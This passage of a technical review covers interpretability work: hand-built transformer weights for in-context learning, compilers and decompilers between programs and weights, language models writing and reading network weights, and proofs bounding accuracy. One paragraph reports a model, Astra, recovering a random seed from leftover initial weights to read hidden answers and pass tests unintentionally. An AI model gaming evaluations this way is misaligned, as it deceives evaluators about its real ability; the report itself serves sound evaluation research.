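
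This complete failure is less damaging to the explanation than it sounds, because waves that explain 93–98% of the variance are typically off by 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. With ten values to compare, at least one will almost always round differently. The network computes the sines and cosines in the explanation, but only approximately.

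## Hand-built weights for learning from examples in a prompt

Researchers can also work in the reverse order. They pick an algorithm that would solve a task, write weights that carry it out, and check whether training produces the same weights.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) uses hand-built weights to test an explanation of in-context learning, a transformer's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. For instance, a language model given three English words with their French translations will often translate a fourth.

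The prompts use numbers instead of words. In the main experiments, each prompt contains ten examples, and each example pairs an input of ten numbers between −1 and 1 with an answer. A hidden linear rule produces the answer by multiplying each input number by its own coefficient and adding the results. The prompt ends with a new input, whose answer the network has to predict. Every prompt has a different rule, so the network can't store the rule in its weights and has to work it out from the examples.

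### One step of gradient descent

One way to find the hidden rule is gradient descent, the step-by-step method that also trains neural networks, applied here to the rule's coefficients w. With N examples, the error that it lowers is

(1/2N) × [(w·x₁ − y₁)² + … + (w·x_N − y_N)²]

Here w·x means multiplying the matching entries of w and x and adding up the products. For two inputs, the same operation measures how far they overlap. If all coefficients start at zero, one step of size η changes them to

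w = (η/N)(y₁x₁ + … + y_N x_N)

The prediction for a new input x is therefore

w·x = (η/N)[y₁(x₁·x) + … + y_N(x_N·x)]

This is a sum of the example answers, each weighted by how far its input overlaps with the new input.

A linear attention layer computes this kind of sum. In an attention layer, each position in the prompt has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. To update a position, the layer measures how much that position's query overlaps with each example's key, then adds up the examples' values, weighted by these overlaps. Before adding, standard attention applies a softmax function, which turns the overlaps into positive shares that add up to 1. Linear attention uses the overlaps directly. A linear attention layer carries out the gradient step if the keys are the example inputs, the values are the example answers, the query is the new input, and the result is multiplied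 by η/N.

Suppose the hidden rule is twice the first number plus the second, and the new input is (1, 2). The correct answer is 4.

| Example input | Answer | Overlap with (1, 2) | Answer × overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The last column adds up to 11. With a step size of 0.8 and two examples, η/N is 0.4, so the layer predicts 0.4 × 11 = 4.4. One step of gradient descent gives coefficients of 0.4 × (5, 3) = (2, 1.2), which also predict 2 + 2.4 = 4.4.

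The layer updates the examples too, by subtracting from each answer what the new coefficients predict for it. This leaves 2 − 2 = 0 for the first example and 3 − 3.2 = −0.2 for the second. A second layer with the same weights applies the formula to these remainders and adds 0.4 × (0 × 1 − 0.2 × 3) = −0.24, which brings the prediction to 4.16. A second step of gradient descent would do the same, so a stack of layers can carry out one step per layer. (To make the subtraction work, the construction uses the negative of each answer as the value and reverses the sign of the prediction at the end.)

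For inputs of ten numbers, a single layer's prediction depends on 121 numbers, after the weight matrices that always act as a pair are multiplied together. The construction sets 110 of these numbers to 0 and ten to 1. The last contains the step size, which von Oswald and colleagues chose by testing different values on 10,000 tasks. They copied nothing from a trained network, so this is a clean-room rebuild.

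### Comparing the built and trained layers

They then trained a single linear attention layer, using 2,048 new prompts for every update, and compared it with the hand-built layer on 10,000 further tasks. They measured the difference between the two layers' predictions and how sensitive each prediction was to each of the ten numbers in the new input. Because both predictions are linear in that input, these sensitivities are the coefficients each layer computes from the examples. After training, the predictions and coefficients matched almost perfectly, and the two layers had the same loss.

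The match is more informative because one gradient step isn't a very good solution. Ten noiseless examples are enough to determine ten coefficients exactly, but the best single step removes only about half of the expected squared error. A trained layer that used a much better method would have had a visibly lower loss.

Next, they tested both layers on inputs larger than those in training, and both losses rose steeply and by the same amount. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a linear attention layer multiplies three quantities from the prompt together. Doubling all inputs and answers therefore makes its output eight times as large, whatever its weights are. In the example above, the prediction would rise from 4.4 to 35.2, while the correct answer would rise only to 8. Stronger evidence is that the layers also behaved almost identically on inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace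 distributions, which neither had encountered in training or tuning.

The researchers had optimised both layers for a single step, and both soon diverged when applied repeatedly. When they reduced each update to 75% of its original size, both layers improved steadily over 50 repetitions, and their losses fell in the same way.

### Averaging the two sets of weights

A trained layer could match the built one in all these tests and still have different weights. To check for this, von Oswald and colleagues built a third layer by averaging the two sets of weights.

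Averaging is a strict test because the average of two good networks often performs badly. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. It returns its input unchanged if both weights are 1 or if both are −1. Averaging these two sets of weights gives 0 and 0, so the averaged network always outputs 0.

As with ReLU neurons, scaling up an attention layer's combined key and query weights while scaling down its combined value and output weights can leave its output unchanged. The researchers therefore rescaled the trained weights to match the built ones before averaging the two.

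The averaged layer had the same loss as the trained and built layers, both inside and outside the training range. The equal loss of the trained and built layers shows that the trained layer performs as well as gradient descent, and the success of the average shows that their weights are also compatible, number by number. The two sets of weights could still differ in ways that hardly affect the output, but the layer is small enough to compare them directly. After rescaling, a plot of the trained weights looks the same as one of the built weights.

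The match is close partly because the layer can do little else. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best weights for a simplified linear transformer perform one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which can use different step sizes in different directions. In the experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, the inputs vary equally in every direction, so the best step size is the same in every direction, as in ordinary gradient descent. Training therefore only had to find the best weights to produce the match. A larger network has many more ways to solve the task, so the same argument may not apply to it.

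The built weights predict the result of training only if the training tasks are varied enough. When von Oswald and colleagues reused a fixed set of tasks instead of generating new ones, the trained layer failed to match gradient descent if the set was very small. They tried sets of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tasks, and report almost perfect alignment above about 2,000. A likely explanation is that a layer trained on few tasks can lower its loss by adapting to their peculiarities, but can't do this with thousands.

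### Deeper networks and standard attention

If the construction carried over directly to deeper networks, a network with two layers would perform two ordinary gradient steps. In fact, trained networks of this kind did better than that. The researchers could match them only after adding a correction that transforms the inputs between steps:

new x = x − γ(x₁(x₁·x) + … + x_N(x_N·x))

This shrinks the example inputs along the directions in which they vary most, so gradient descent can progress more evenly in all directions. With a suitable value of γ, the formula matched a network that applied the same layer twice, and averaging the weights worked again. But the researchers introduced the correction because the trained networks outperformed ordinary gradient descent, so they had not predicted this match in advance, unlike the one for the single layer.

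With five layers that have separate weights, the construction needed a tuned step size and γ for each layer, ten numbers in all. Its behaviour then matched the trained network's almost perfectly, but the averaged network had a higher loss, so the strictest test no longer supports the construction at this depth. The loss may be higher because the scales of different layers affect one another, which the simple correction doesn't handle.

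Standard attention, which uses softmax, also matched gradient descent less closely. A single softmax head couldn't perform as well as one gradient step. For small overlaps, softmax gives each example a share of roughly (1 + overlap)/N, and the unwanted 1 distorts the sum. Two heads can remove it by subtracting one set of shares from the other. The researchers found this cancellation in the weights of a trained two-head layer. The layer came much closer to gradient descent than a single head did, though not as close as linear attention. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position, also reduced performance and alignment with gradient descent.

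The main experiments made the task easier by placing each input and its answer at the same position in the prompt. When the researchers instead alternated inputs and answers, a network with two attention layers matched one gradient step, not two. Its first layer appeared to copy each answer to the position of its input, which left only the second layer for the gradient step.

### Do pretrained language models work this way?

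Von Oswald and colleagues wrote that they expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process", but they also hypothesised that language models learn from prompts through similar mechanisms. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi dispute this hypothesis in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2024). They accept that a transformer can have weights that perform gradient descent, but argue that this is little evidence about the weights of a model trained on ordinary text. Researchers trained the small networks on the same task they later tested them on, whereas a language model learns to predict the next word and acquires in-context learning along the way.

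Their next objection is that the built weights contain too many zeros. The language model LLaMA-7B represents each word as a list of 4,096 numbers. If the inputs and answers were each that long, the key and query matrices would each be more than 99.99% zeros, while LLaMA's matrices have far fewer weights near zero. But counting zeros is a poor test of what the matrices do. Von Oswald and colleagues note that the construction isn't unique, and that only the products of certain matrices have to match. Rotating every key and query in the same way leaves all their overlaps unchanged but fills the matrices with nonzero numbers. LLaMA's dense matrices therefore don't rule out that it uses gradient descent.

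Shen and colleagues also object to the factor η/N, since the built weights would have to change whenever the number of examples does. Softmax attention partly avoids this limitation of the linear construction, because its shares add up to 1 and so already include a division by roughly N.

Shen and colleagues raise another objection, based on successive versions of the language model GPT-J saved during training. Over the period they studied, the model's weights kept changing, but its ability to sort news articles by topic from examples in a prompt stayed about the same. They conclude that many different sets of weights support in-context learning, so a match for one set proves little about pretrained models. They averaged the change over all key, query and value weights, so they could have missed a small group that stayed constant. Even if such a group exists, nobody has shown that it resembles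 the hand-built weights.

They also tested LLaMA-7B by giving it up to eight examples in a prompt and, separately, fine-tuning it on the same examples, which means training its weights further by gradient descent. The ten most probable next words differed more between the prompted and fine-tuned models than between two prompts that listed the same examples in different orders. The prompted model's answers also depend on the order of the examples, which has no effect on a gradient step averaged over all of them.

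### Replies to the objections

One answer to the argument about order is that gradient descent becomes sensitive to order if it processes the examples one at a time, as Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) point out in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*. However, Shen and colleagues tested two such variants on LLaMA and found that its answers to prompts were still considerably more sensitive to order than the variants were.

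A more important reply is that the two sides often mean different things by gradient descent. In the construction, it adjusts the ten coefficients of a small rule that exists only in the network's activations, whereas in fine-tuning it adjusts the language model's own weights. A model could adjust such a rule without behaving like a fine-tuned model, so the LLaMA tests are mainly evidence against the idea that learning from a prompt works like fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues also tried to test for such a rule by fine-tuning only the value weights of a single layer, but acknowledge that they couldn't search every part of the model where one might be hidden.

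Deutch and colleagues, who drew attention to this confusion, are sceptical of the second idea. They re-examined a study in which Dai and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt change a language model's activations in much the same way as fine-tuning does. On one set of film reviews, the similarity between the two changes was only 0.05, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. An untrained network, which can't learn from examples, scored 0.09. On a second measure, which compares attention patterns, the trained model did better on some datasets. Still, the low scores and the untrained network's result leave little reason to think that prompting is a form of fine-tuning.

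The defenders had already addressed the objection about training in a follow-up a month before the first version of Shen and colleagues' paper. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) concede that the earlier training had "forced" the networks to learn from examples. They instead trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. In the simplest version, each sequence had its own linear transformation, which turned each item into the next.

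A single linear attention layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly. Standard seven-layer transformers improved with longer sequences in nearly the same way as seven steps of a more elaborate algorithm based on gradient descent. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the networks, which makes the agreement more convincing. The transformers could also use examples of a linear rule in a prompt, although they had never trained on that task, which is a good answer to the complaint that the earlier training built in the result. But the sequences were still synthetic, and text doesn't follow a linear rule.

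### The question in 2025 and 2026

For simple networks and data, theorists have since explained much of the match. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a network trained on next-item prediction learns to perform one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, and that otherwise it generally doesn't perform ordinary gradient descent. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) starts from a sparse block structure for the weights, because earlier analyses had shown that training converges to it from suitable initial weights.

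Even for linear rules, researchers disagree about what larger networks do. Fu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that trained transformers approach the solution at the rate of a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the error and typically needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. The correction with γ brings gradient descent closer to a second-order method, so the two accounts may be more similar than their names suggest.

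Recent results on realistic transformers are more general, but they answer a different question. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that a prompt's effect on a transformer block is exactly equivalent to a change in the block's weights. Suppose the attention layer outputs 2 without the examples and 3 with them, and the next weight is 5. With the examples, the result is 3 × 5 = 15. Without them, a weight of 7.5 would give the same result, because 2 × 7.5 = 15. The real calculation uses lists of numbers and matrices, but the principle is the same.

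Such a change exists for almost any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network. The model never computes it, and it generally differs for each new input. Dherin and colleagues also show that the changes from successive examples can be written as gradient steps, but they note that this is true of any series of changes if one can choose the loss freely. To recover the usual loss for a linear rule, they had to choose particular weights, much as von Oswald and colleagues did. But in a small transformer trained on linear rules, they found that the implied changes pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning.

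*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the proof to a block modelled on Google's language model Gemma. This brings it closer to the models that Shen and colleagues had in mind, but because the equivalence also holds for untrained weights, it can't show which algorithm a model learned in training. To find that out, researchers would have to identify particular attention heads in a pretrained model and compare their weights with the hand-built ones, as von Oswald and colleagues did for a single layer.

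## Programs recovered from transformers and weights written by machine

In most of the rebuilds so far, a person had to find the algorithm and then work out weights for it. Software can now do part of both jobs. Compilers turn programs into weights, and decompilers turn trained networks into programs. In 2026, general-purpose language models began to do some of both.

### From a program to weights

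RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. Its operations match what the parts of a transformer can do. Select compares every pair of positions in the input and marks those that meet a condition, which corresponds to an attention pattern. Aggregate combines the values at the marked positions, which corresponds to the rest of an attention head. Other operations work on each position separately, as a transformer's neurons do.

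Two lines in this style are enough to count how often each token (a word or symbol in the input) occurs:

    same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
    count = aggregate_sum(same, ones)

The first line marks all pairs of equal tokens, and the second counts the marks for each token. For the input 1, 5, 1, 2, the result is 2, 1, 2, 1.

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights without any training. Attention averages instead of adding, so a head can't count tokens by giving each one a value of 1, because the average is 1 however many there are. One solution is to put a start marker in front of every input. The compiler sets the query and key weights so that each token has an overlap of 20 with the marker and with every copy of itself, and 0 with everything else. Softmax then divides nearly all the attention equally among the marker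 and the copies. With a value of 1 on the marker and 0 on the tokens, the head outputs 1/3 for a token that occurs twice, and 1/(count + 1) in general. A layer of ReLU neurons then converts these fractions into counts, turning 1/2 into 1, 1/3 into 2, and so on.

Rousell's *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation* gives explicit rules for a similar compiler. For example, a neuron that should respond only when the current and previous words are both names gets a weight of 1 from each of these two features and a bias of −1. The neurons in the lookup table for modular addition worked in the same way. Rousell's language also lets features overlap, as they do in superposition. Rousell criticizes RASP and Tracr for putting ease of writing programs ahead of realism.

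Researchers know which algorithm a compiled network runs, so they can check whether an interpretability method finds that algorithm. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, point out that no established method yields provably correct explanations of real transformers. They use a benchmark that starts from Tracr's weights and trains a second transformer to carry out the same computation with more ordinary-looking weights.

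Compiling an explanation forces its author to fill in the details, but the explanation can still be incomplete. Rousell compiled the textbook account of induction, in which a transformer finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. Rousell cites a measurement in which this account explained only 35% of the improvement in loss due to a real induction head.

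### From a trained transformer to a program

Several earlier decompilers worked on networks that Tracr had compiled from programs, so there was always a program to recover. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start instead from small transformers that learned their tasks by ordinary training.

Huang and colleagues first rewrite the whole network as a program in their own version of RASP. In the first layer, the list of numbers at each position is the sum of a part for the token and a part for its place in the input. The overlap between a query and a key is therefore a sum of four terms: token with token, token with place, place with token, and place with place. Each term becomes a select line. For the token–token line, they multiply the network's weight matrices together to get a table with a row for each possible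 query token and a column for each possible key token. A person can read this table, whereas the original matrices act on activations with no obvious meaning.

The rewriting is exact only if a fixed linear formula can replace layer normalisation. It also produces far too many lines, because each layer's output feeds into all the later layers. For finding the most frequent token, a network with one layer of four heads becomes 56 lines, and one with four such layers becomes 16,201,616 lines.

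The second step shortens the program through interventions. Each connection between lines gets a gate that, when closed, replaces what passes through with a constant or, for some connections, a simpler version. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the original's. Huang and colleagues then try to replace the remaining tables with standard ones, such as "the same token" or "the position just before". Both programs for the most frequent token shrink to equivalent three-line versions, which average the tokens over all positions and give the highest logit to the token with the largest share.

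To check a program, they run it and the original network on random inputs of up to 150 tokens. An input counts as a match only if both give the same output at every scored position. They accept programs that match on at least 90% of inputs and choose the shortest.

The networks had trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens. On eight algorithmic tasks, including sorting and copying a list without repeats, some networks worked on longer inputs, and the method recovered programs from them. It failed on copying with repeats, binary addition, and deciding whether the number of 1s is even, three tasks on which no network worked for longer inputs. Huang and colleagues also tested 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as properly nested brackets. Networks for 14 of the languages worked on longer inputs, and the method recovered programs for nine of those 14. It failed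 on the three languages whose networks did not work on longer inputs.

Huang and colleagues think the failures on the weaker networks suggest that these networks contain no short program. That is plausible for the addition network, which got only half of even the short sums right. But the method can also miss a simple algorithm. It recovered programs for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 levels deep but not for 3, although the network for 3 levels made no mistakes in testing. The linear formula for layer normalisation didn't work for that network.

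A recovered program is a kind of parameter-extracted rebuild, because it has the form of a RASP program but takes some of its tables from the network. Its high agreement with the network is partly a result of the search, which trains the gates and refits the neurons to reproduce the network's outputs. The shortness of the programs is better evidence, because a three-line program, like the small one behind the handwritten curve detectors, has little room for a lookup table. Consistency across training runs is also evidence. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks to find the most frequent token, each from a different random start. Pruning left seven different sets of connections, but all ten networks yielded the same program.

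### A perfect score with counterexamples

A 90% threshold allows disagreement on one input in ten, and even a score of 100% on random inputs can leave mistakes undetected. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (2026), Lee, Oozeer and Quirke studied a type of transformer that Friedman, Wettig and Chen designed in 2023 to be readable as code. Training gradually turns each part of the network into a simple discrete rule, and software then converts the trained network to Python.

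One of these programs learned to count how often each token occurs, and it got every sequence in its test sample right. Lee and colleagues then used a solver to search for inputs on which the program violates a logical specification. The solver found that, given a sequence of seven 4s, the program outputs 6 at every position instead of 7.

The cause of the error was visible in the code. The counting lines, which closely resemble the two above, correctly arrive at seven. But the program has to choose its answer from a list of labels taken from the training data, and the list ended at 6 because no training example had 7 as its answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks. All five were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of one to seven numbers, where each number can take six values.

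A second network of the same design, trained without the extra examples, was wrong on 42 of these inputs, or about one in 8,000. A tester who drew 2,000 inputs uniformly at random would have a 78% chance of missing all 42. The tester would need about 24,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one. In general, n random tests without an error show only that the error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

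The same limit applies to rebuilds. Suppose a researcher claims that the faulty program counts the copies of each token and outputs the count. A network rebuilt from this explanation would answer 7 for seven copies of 4, unlike the original, but the two would agree on every input in the sampled test. The explanation would be right about the counting but wrong about the last step, and the test wouldn't detect the error. Testers can do better by adding extreme inputs, such as the longest and most repetitive ones, or by having a solver search for an input on which the two networks differ. A solver is practical only for short inputs. On a related counting task, Lee and colleagues' solver needed about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven and hadn't finished length eight after eight hours. Guarantees over all inputs require an exhaustive check like theirs or a proof.

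Readable code can also be hard to understand. A program for ranking numbers by frequency ran to over 2,000 lines. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should have returned 4, 3, 1 but returned 4, 4, 1. It had correctly counted four 4s. For the second position, 3 scored 15.894 and 4 scored 15.797 before the program factored in the count, which lowered the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445. Lee and colleagues could explain this mistake, but they didn't recover the full ranking algorithm.

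### Weights written by a language model

A compiler needs a program in a formal language. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra can instead write weights from a description in ordinary language. For example, it wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a small version of the video game Breakout, in which a paddle keeps a ball in play to knock out bricks. Astra wrote them in a single reply, without running any code.

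Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated this experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). The original network had scored 517, and their three networks scored 514, 550 and 307. They also asked Astra to write networks for two versions of the game that they had invented, one mirrored and one upside-down. These networks averaged 515, while a network Astra had written for the standard game scored almost nothing on either version. Astra was therefore working from the rules it was given rather than recalling a network from its training data.

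Only 815 of the original network's weights are nonzero. Goworek and colleagues then tested whether language models could turn such a network back into a program. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could analyse the weights of one of Astra's networks but not run it. Each wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both programs predict where the ball will land and move the paddle there. Both models also found that the network ignores the bricks.

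The agreement is complete, but the case is unusually easy because the network was originally written as a program. A network trained on the same game uses nearly all of its weights. Astra did much worse at recognising handwritten digits, a task that no short program solves well. Its networks were right on 49.6% of images on average, compared with 82.0% for matching each image to the average picture of each digit and 96.7% for a trained network of the same size. Rebuilding a network this way therefore seems most promising when the explanation is already close to a program.

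### Reading trained weights

Explaining a trained network is harder. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games, two of which they designed, and gave Astra only the weights and a general description of the inputs. Astra found the layout of each game but mostly missed the rules. In a mole-hitting game, for example, it located all nine holes but didn't work out which action hits a mole. The layout is easy to find because the first layer's weights are larger where objects appear on the board, and a simple heat map also shows it.

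According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457.

A language model interpreting weights can also fill gaps with what it knows about famous datasets. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures of animals and vehicles, after changing the order of the outputs. The model correctly found that four of the outputs belonged together, but it named them according to the usual order, so it mistook automobiles and trucks for deer and horses. This was a single run without tools, but it shows how an explanation can misinterpret a real pattern in the weights.

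Language models can do much more with tools. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested Astra on 210 tasks that involved building, changing or analysing small networks. Astra could write and run its own analysis programs, but it could run the networks at most 50 times and could not train them or fit an answer to their outputs. It had one attempt at each of the 1,461 task instances and passed 1,218 (83%).

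| What determines the correct answer | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 | 100% |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | 256 of 271 | 94% |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra didn't receive | 514 of 742 | 69% |

(The 83% leaves out 149 failures on instances for which nobody had demonstrated a permitted solution. Counting them would lower the pass rate to 76%.)

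In almost half of the instances it passed (570), Astra never ran the network. One group of tasks used a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself at every step. Astra had to find how many steps each output takes to repeat. The answer could be more than 10 trillion, but a single run showed only 1,024 steps. Astra read the periods of the network's six counters from the weights, calculated the answer from them, and passed all 20 instances.

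Astra also did not run the network in 163 of its 243 failures. On the tasks that depended on unseen data, it failed 41% of the time when it didn't run the network and 20% of the time when it ran it at least once. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that running the network would have helped, but the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani examined did involve assumptions that Astra hadn't properly checked.

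In one case, Astra had to merge pairs of similar dog breeds into single classes by rewriting a classifier's last layer. It used the average of the two breeds' weights, or a blend close to it, and failed on all ten networks. Suppose one breed has weights of (4, 0) on two features, the other has (0, 4), and a photograph of the first breed produces the features (1, 0). The original logit is 4, but the averaged weights (2, 2) give only 2, so an unrelated class with a logit of 3 would win. Taking the larger weight for each feature gives (4, 4) and keeps the logit at 4. That rule passed on eight of the ten networks.

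The newer GPT-6.2 Astra passed 29 of 30 instances chosen because the original Astra had done worst on them, while the original passed 13. This selection exaggerates the gap between the models, but the result shows that permitted methods can solve nearly all of these instances.

### More attempts and more false passes

If writing weights takes little effort, rebuilding could become a better test of an explanation. The handwritten curve detectors didn't show whether someone outside the project could have built them from the published description. A researcher could now give such a description to a language model that has never seen the original's weights, ask it for a network, and repeat this with several rival descriptions. If only one description leads to networks that match the original, that is evidence for it, but if several do, the test doesn't show which of them is right.

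But more attempts also give a wrong explanation more chances to pass. If a wrong explanation has a 2% chance of passing each time someone adjusts its unspecified details, it has an 87% chance of passing at least once in 100 independent attempts. The chance is higher if the writer sees which inputs failed, because the writer can then patch each mismatch separately until the rebuild is partly a lookup table.

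A language model may also pass a test in a way the test's designers didn't intend. In early versions of some of Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's tasks, training had left some of the networks' random starting weights unchanged. On 15 instances, Astra used these weights to recover the seed of the random number generator. In one case it then regenerated the starting weights and read off the hidden answers. The researchers excluded these instances and rebuilt the tasks. Passes on one of the rebuilt tasks then fell from four out of five to none.

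A higher score can mislead in a similar way. In Takehi and colleagues' most cited result, Astra edited 0.016% of a small language model's weights and raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) recounts that 93% of the unedited model's answers had hit the length limit because its reasoning looped. The edit mostly let the model finish its answers and didn't teach it any mathematics.

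Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's rules allow one attempt, keep the test data hidden and forbid fitting to the network's outputs. These rules would also suit rebuilds written by a language model. Researchers who allow several attempts should choose the best rebuild using one set of inputs, test it on another set that the language model has never seen, and report how many attempts they made.

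## Proofs that bound the gap between the rebuilt and the original network

A rebuilt network that matches the original on every tested input may still differ from it on an untested one, as with the program that miscounted seven 4s. If a researcher can prove that the original's logits stay close to the rebuilt network's on every possible input, they can use the rebuilt network to guarantee that the original answers at least a certain share of those inputs correctly.

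### How a margin absorbs errors

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, wrote a program that produces such guarantees. It takes a trained network and an explanation of that network, and works in four steps:

1. Build an idealized model, a rebuilt network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the idealized model's margin on each input, or a number that the margin can't fall below.
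3. Calculate a limit on how far the original's logits can be from the idealized model's on that input.
4. Count the inputs on which the margin is larger than this limit.

For an input with the correct answer c, the exact condition is

f̃(c) − max f̃(z) > max |f̃(z) − f(z)| + f̃(c) − f(c)

Here f̃ is the idealized model's logit, f is the original's, and z ranges over the wrong answers. The left side is the margin, and the right side is the largest error on any wrong answer plus the amount by which the original's correct logit is below the idealized one.

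Suppose the idealized model gives the correct answer a logit of 12 and the best wrong answer 7, a margin of 5. If each of the original's logits is within 2 of the idealized model's, the original gives the correct answer at least 10 and every wrong answer at most 9, so it must be right. If the logits can differ by 3, the correct answer's may drop to 9 and a wrong answer's may rise to 10. The original could still be right, but the program can't certify it.

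The resulting bound cannot exceed the original network's true accuracy, so a false explanation can only produce a low bound. For Swaroop's networks that got only 0.4% of test sums right, a valid bound on the same sums could not exceed 0.4%, however well their rebuilds performed.

Wu and colleagues fitted their explanation to each network several times and kept the version with the highest bound. This could inflate the score in an ordinary test on sampled inputs, but it is safe here because every version gives a valid bound.

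### Why the length of the proof matters

A researcher can also prove a network's accuracy by running it on every possible input, which gives the exact figure and requires no understanding of how the network works. At the other extreme, anyone can guarantee an accuracy of at least 0% without looking at the network.

An explanation is useful to the extent that it does better than these two, with a bound close to the true accuracy and a proof much shorter than checking every input. Either quality is easy to get alone. A list of the network's answers to every input is perfectly accurate, but checking it takes as long as running the network on all of them. A description that leaves out half the network may be quick to check, but the possible errors would probably exceed the margin.

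Jason Gross, who worked on several of these studies, describes the proofs as a way to measure how much an explanation compresses a network (AXRP, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, 2025). *Evaluating Explanations* calls the approach promising because it grades accuracy and simplicity together, though one of its two authors, Louis Jaburi, also worked on the proofs by Wu and colleagues. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) also measures both faithfulness and complexity, and treats the search for a good explanation as an optimisation problem.

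### Finding the largest of four numbers

The approach comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head and no layer of neurons. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to check them all.

According to the explanation, the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The order of the numbers and the connection that bypasses the head hardly matter.

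The first shortcut works because an attention head outputs a weighted average. For example, the network must be right on the input 50, 20, 10, 30 if it is right on all the simpler inputs that keep the 50 and the final 30 but contain only one other number, such as 50, 20, 20, 30 and 50, 10, 10, 30. A proof therefore needs to consider only combinations of three numbers, on the order of 64³, or about 260,000.

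Shorter proofs consider only pairs of numbers and must assume the worst case for the third. The table gives average results for four of the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
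| Pairs of numbers, without averaging | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two proofs are about equally long, but one also uses a fact from the explanation, that some parts of the network barely respond to one of their inputs. This better proof uses the average over that input and assumes the worst only about the small deviations from it, which doubles the bound.

The bound also tends to be higher when the explanation fits the network better. Some of the short proofs replace the head's table of attention scores with a single pattern that depends only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was generally higher for networks whose real table was closer to that pattern. This supports using the bound to grade the explanation, although even in the clearest case, closeness to the pattern accounted for only 41% of the variation in the bound between networks.

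### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to these proofs is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the small differences between the network and the explanation that follow no known pattern. Unlike a replacement test, a proof has to allow for the worst possible value of each unexplained part.

Suppose 100 small errors each move a logit by 0.05, some up and some down. If their directions are unrelated, they typically add up to about 0.5, which is too small to change the answer when the margin is 5. But unless the researcher can prove that the errors partly cancel, they have to allow for a total of 5. The correct logit could then be 5 too low and a wrong one 5 too high, so the margin would have to be more than 10 to guarantee the same answer.

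Errors grow faster when the network multiplies several matrices together. The attention scores, for example, come from a product that includes the embedding, query and key matrices. Gross and colleagues could replace the whole product with a simple pattern with little added error. When they instead simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that the way such errors cancel in a real network often has no short explanation. If so, a proof may fail to give a useful bound even when the explanation of the network contains everything a person would want to know.

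### Two explanations of the same networks

Wu and colleagues used proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that had learned the operation of a group. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. Addition modulo p is one such operation. Their main case is S₅, the group of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, from 120² = 14,400 possible pairs, and must output their combination. It has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons.

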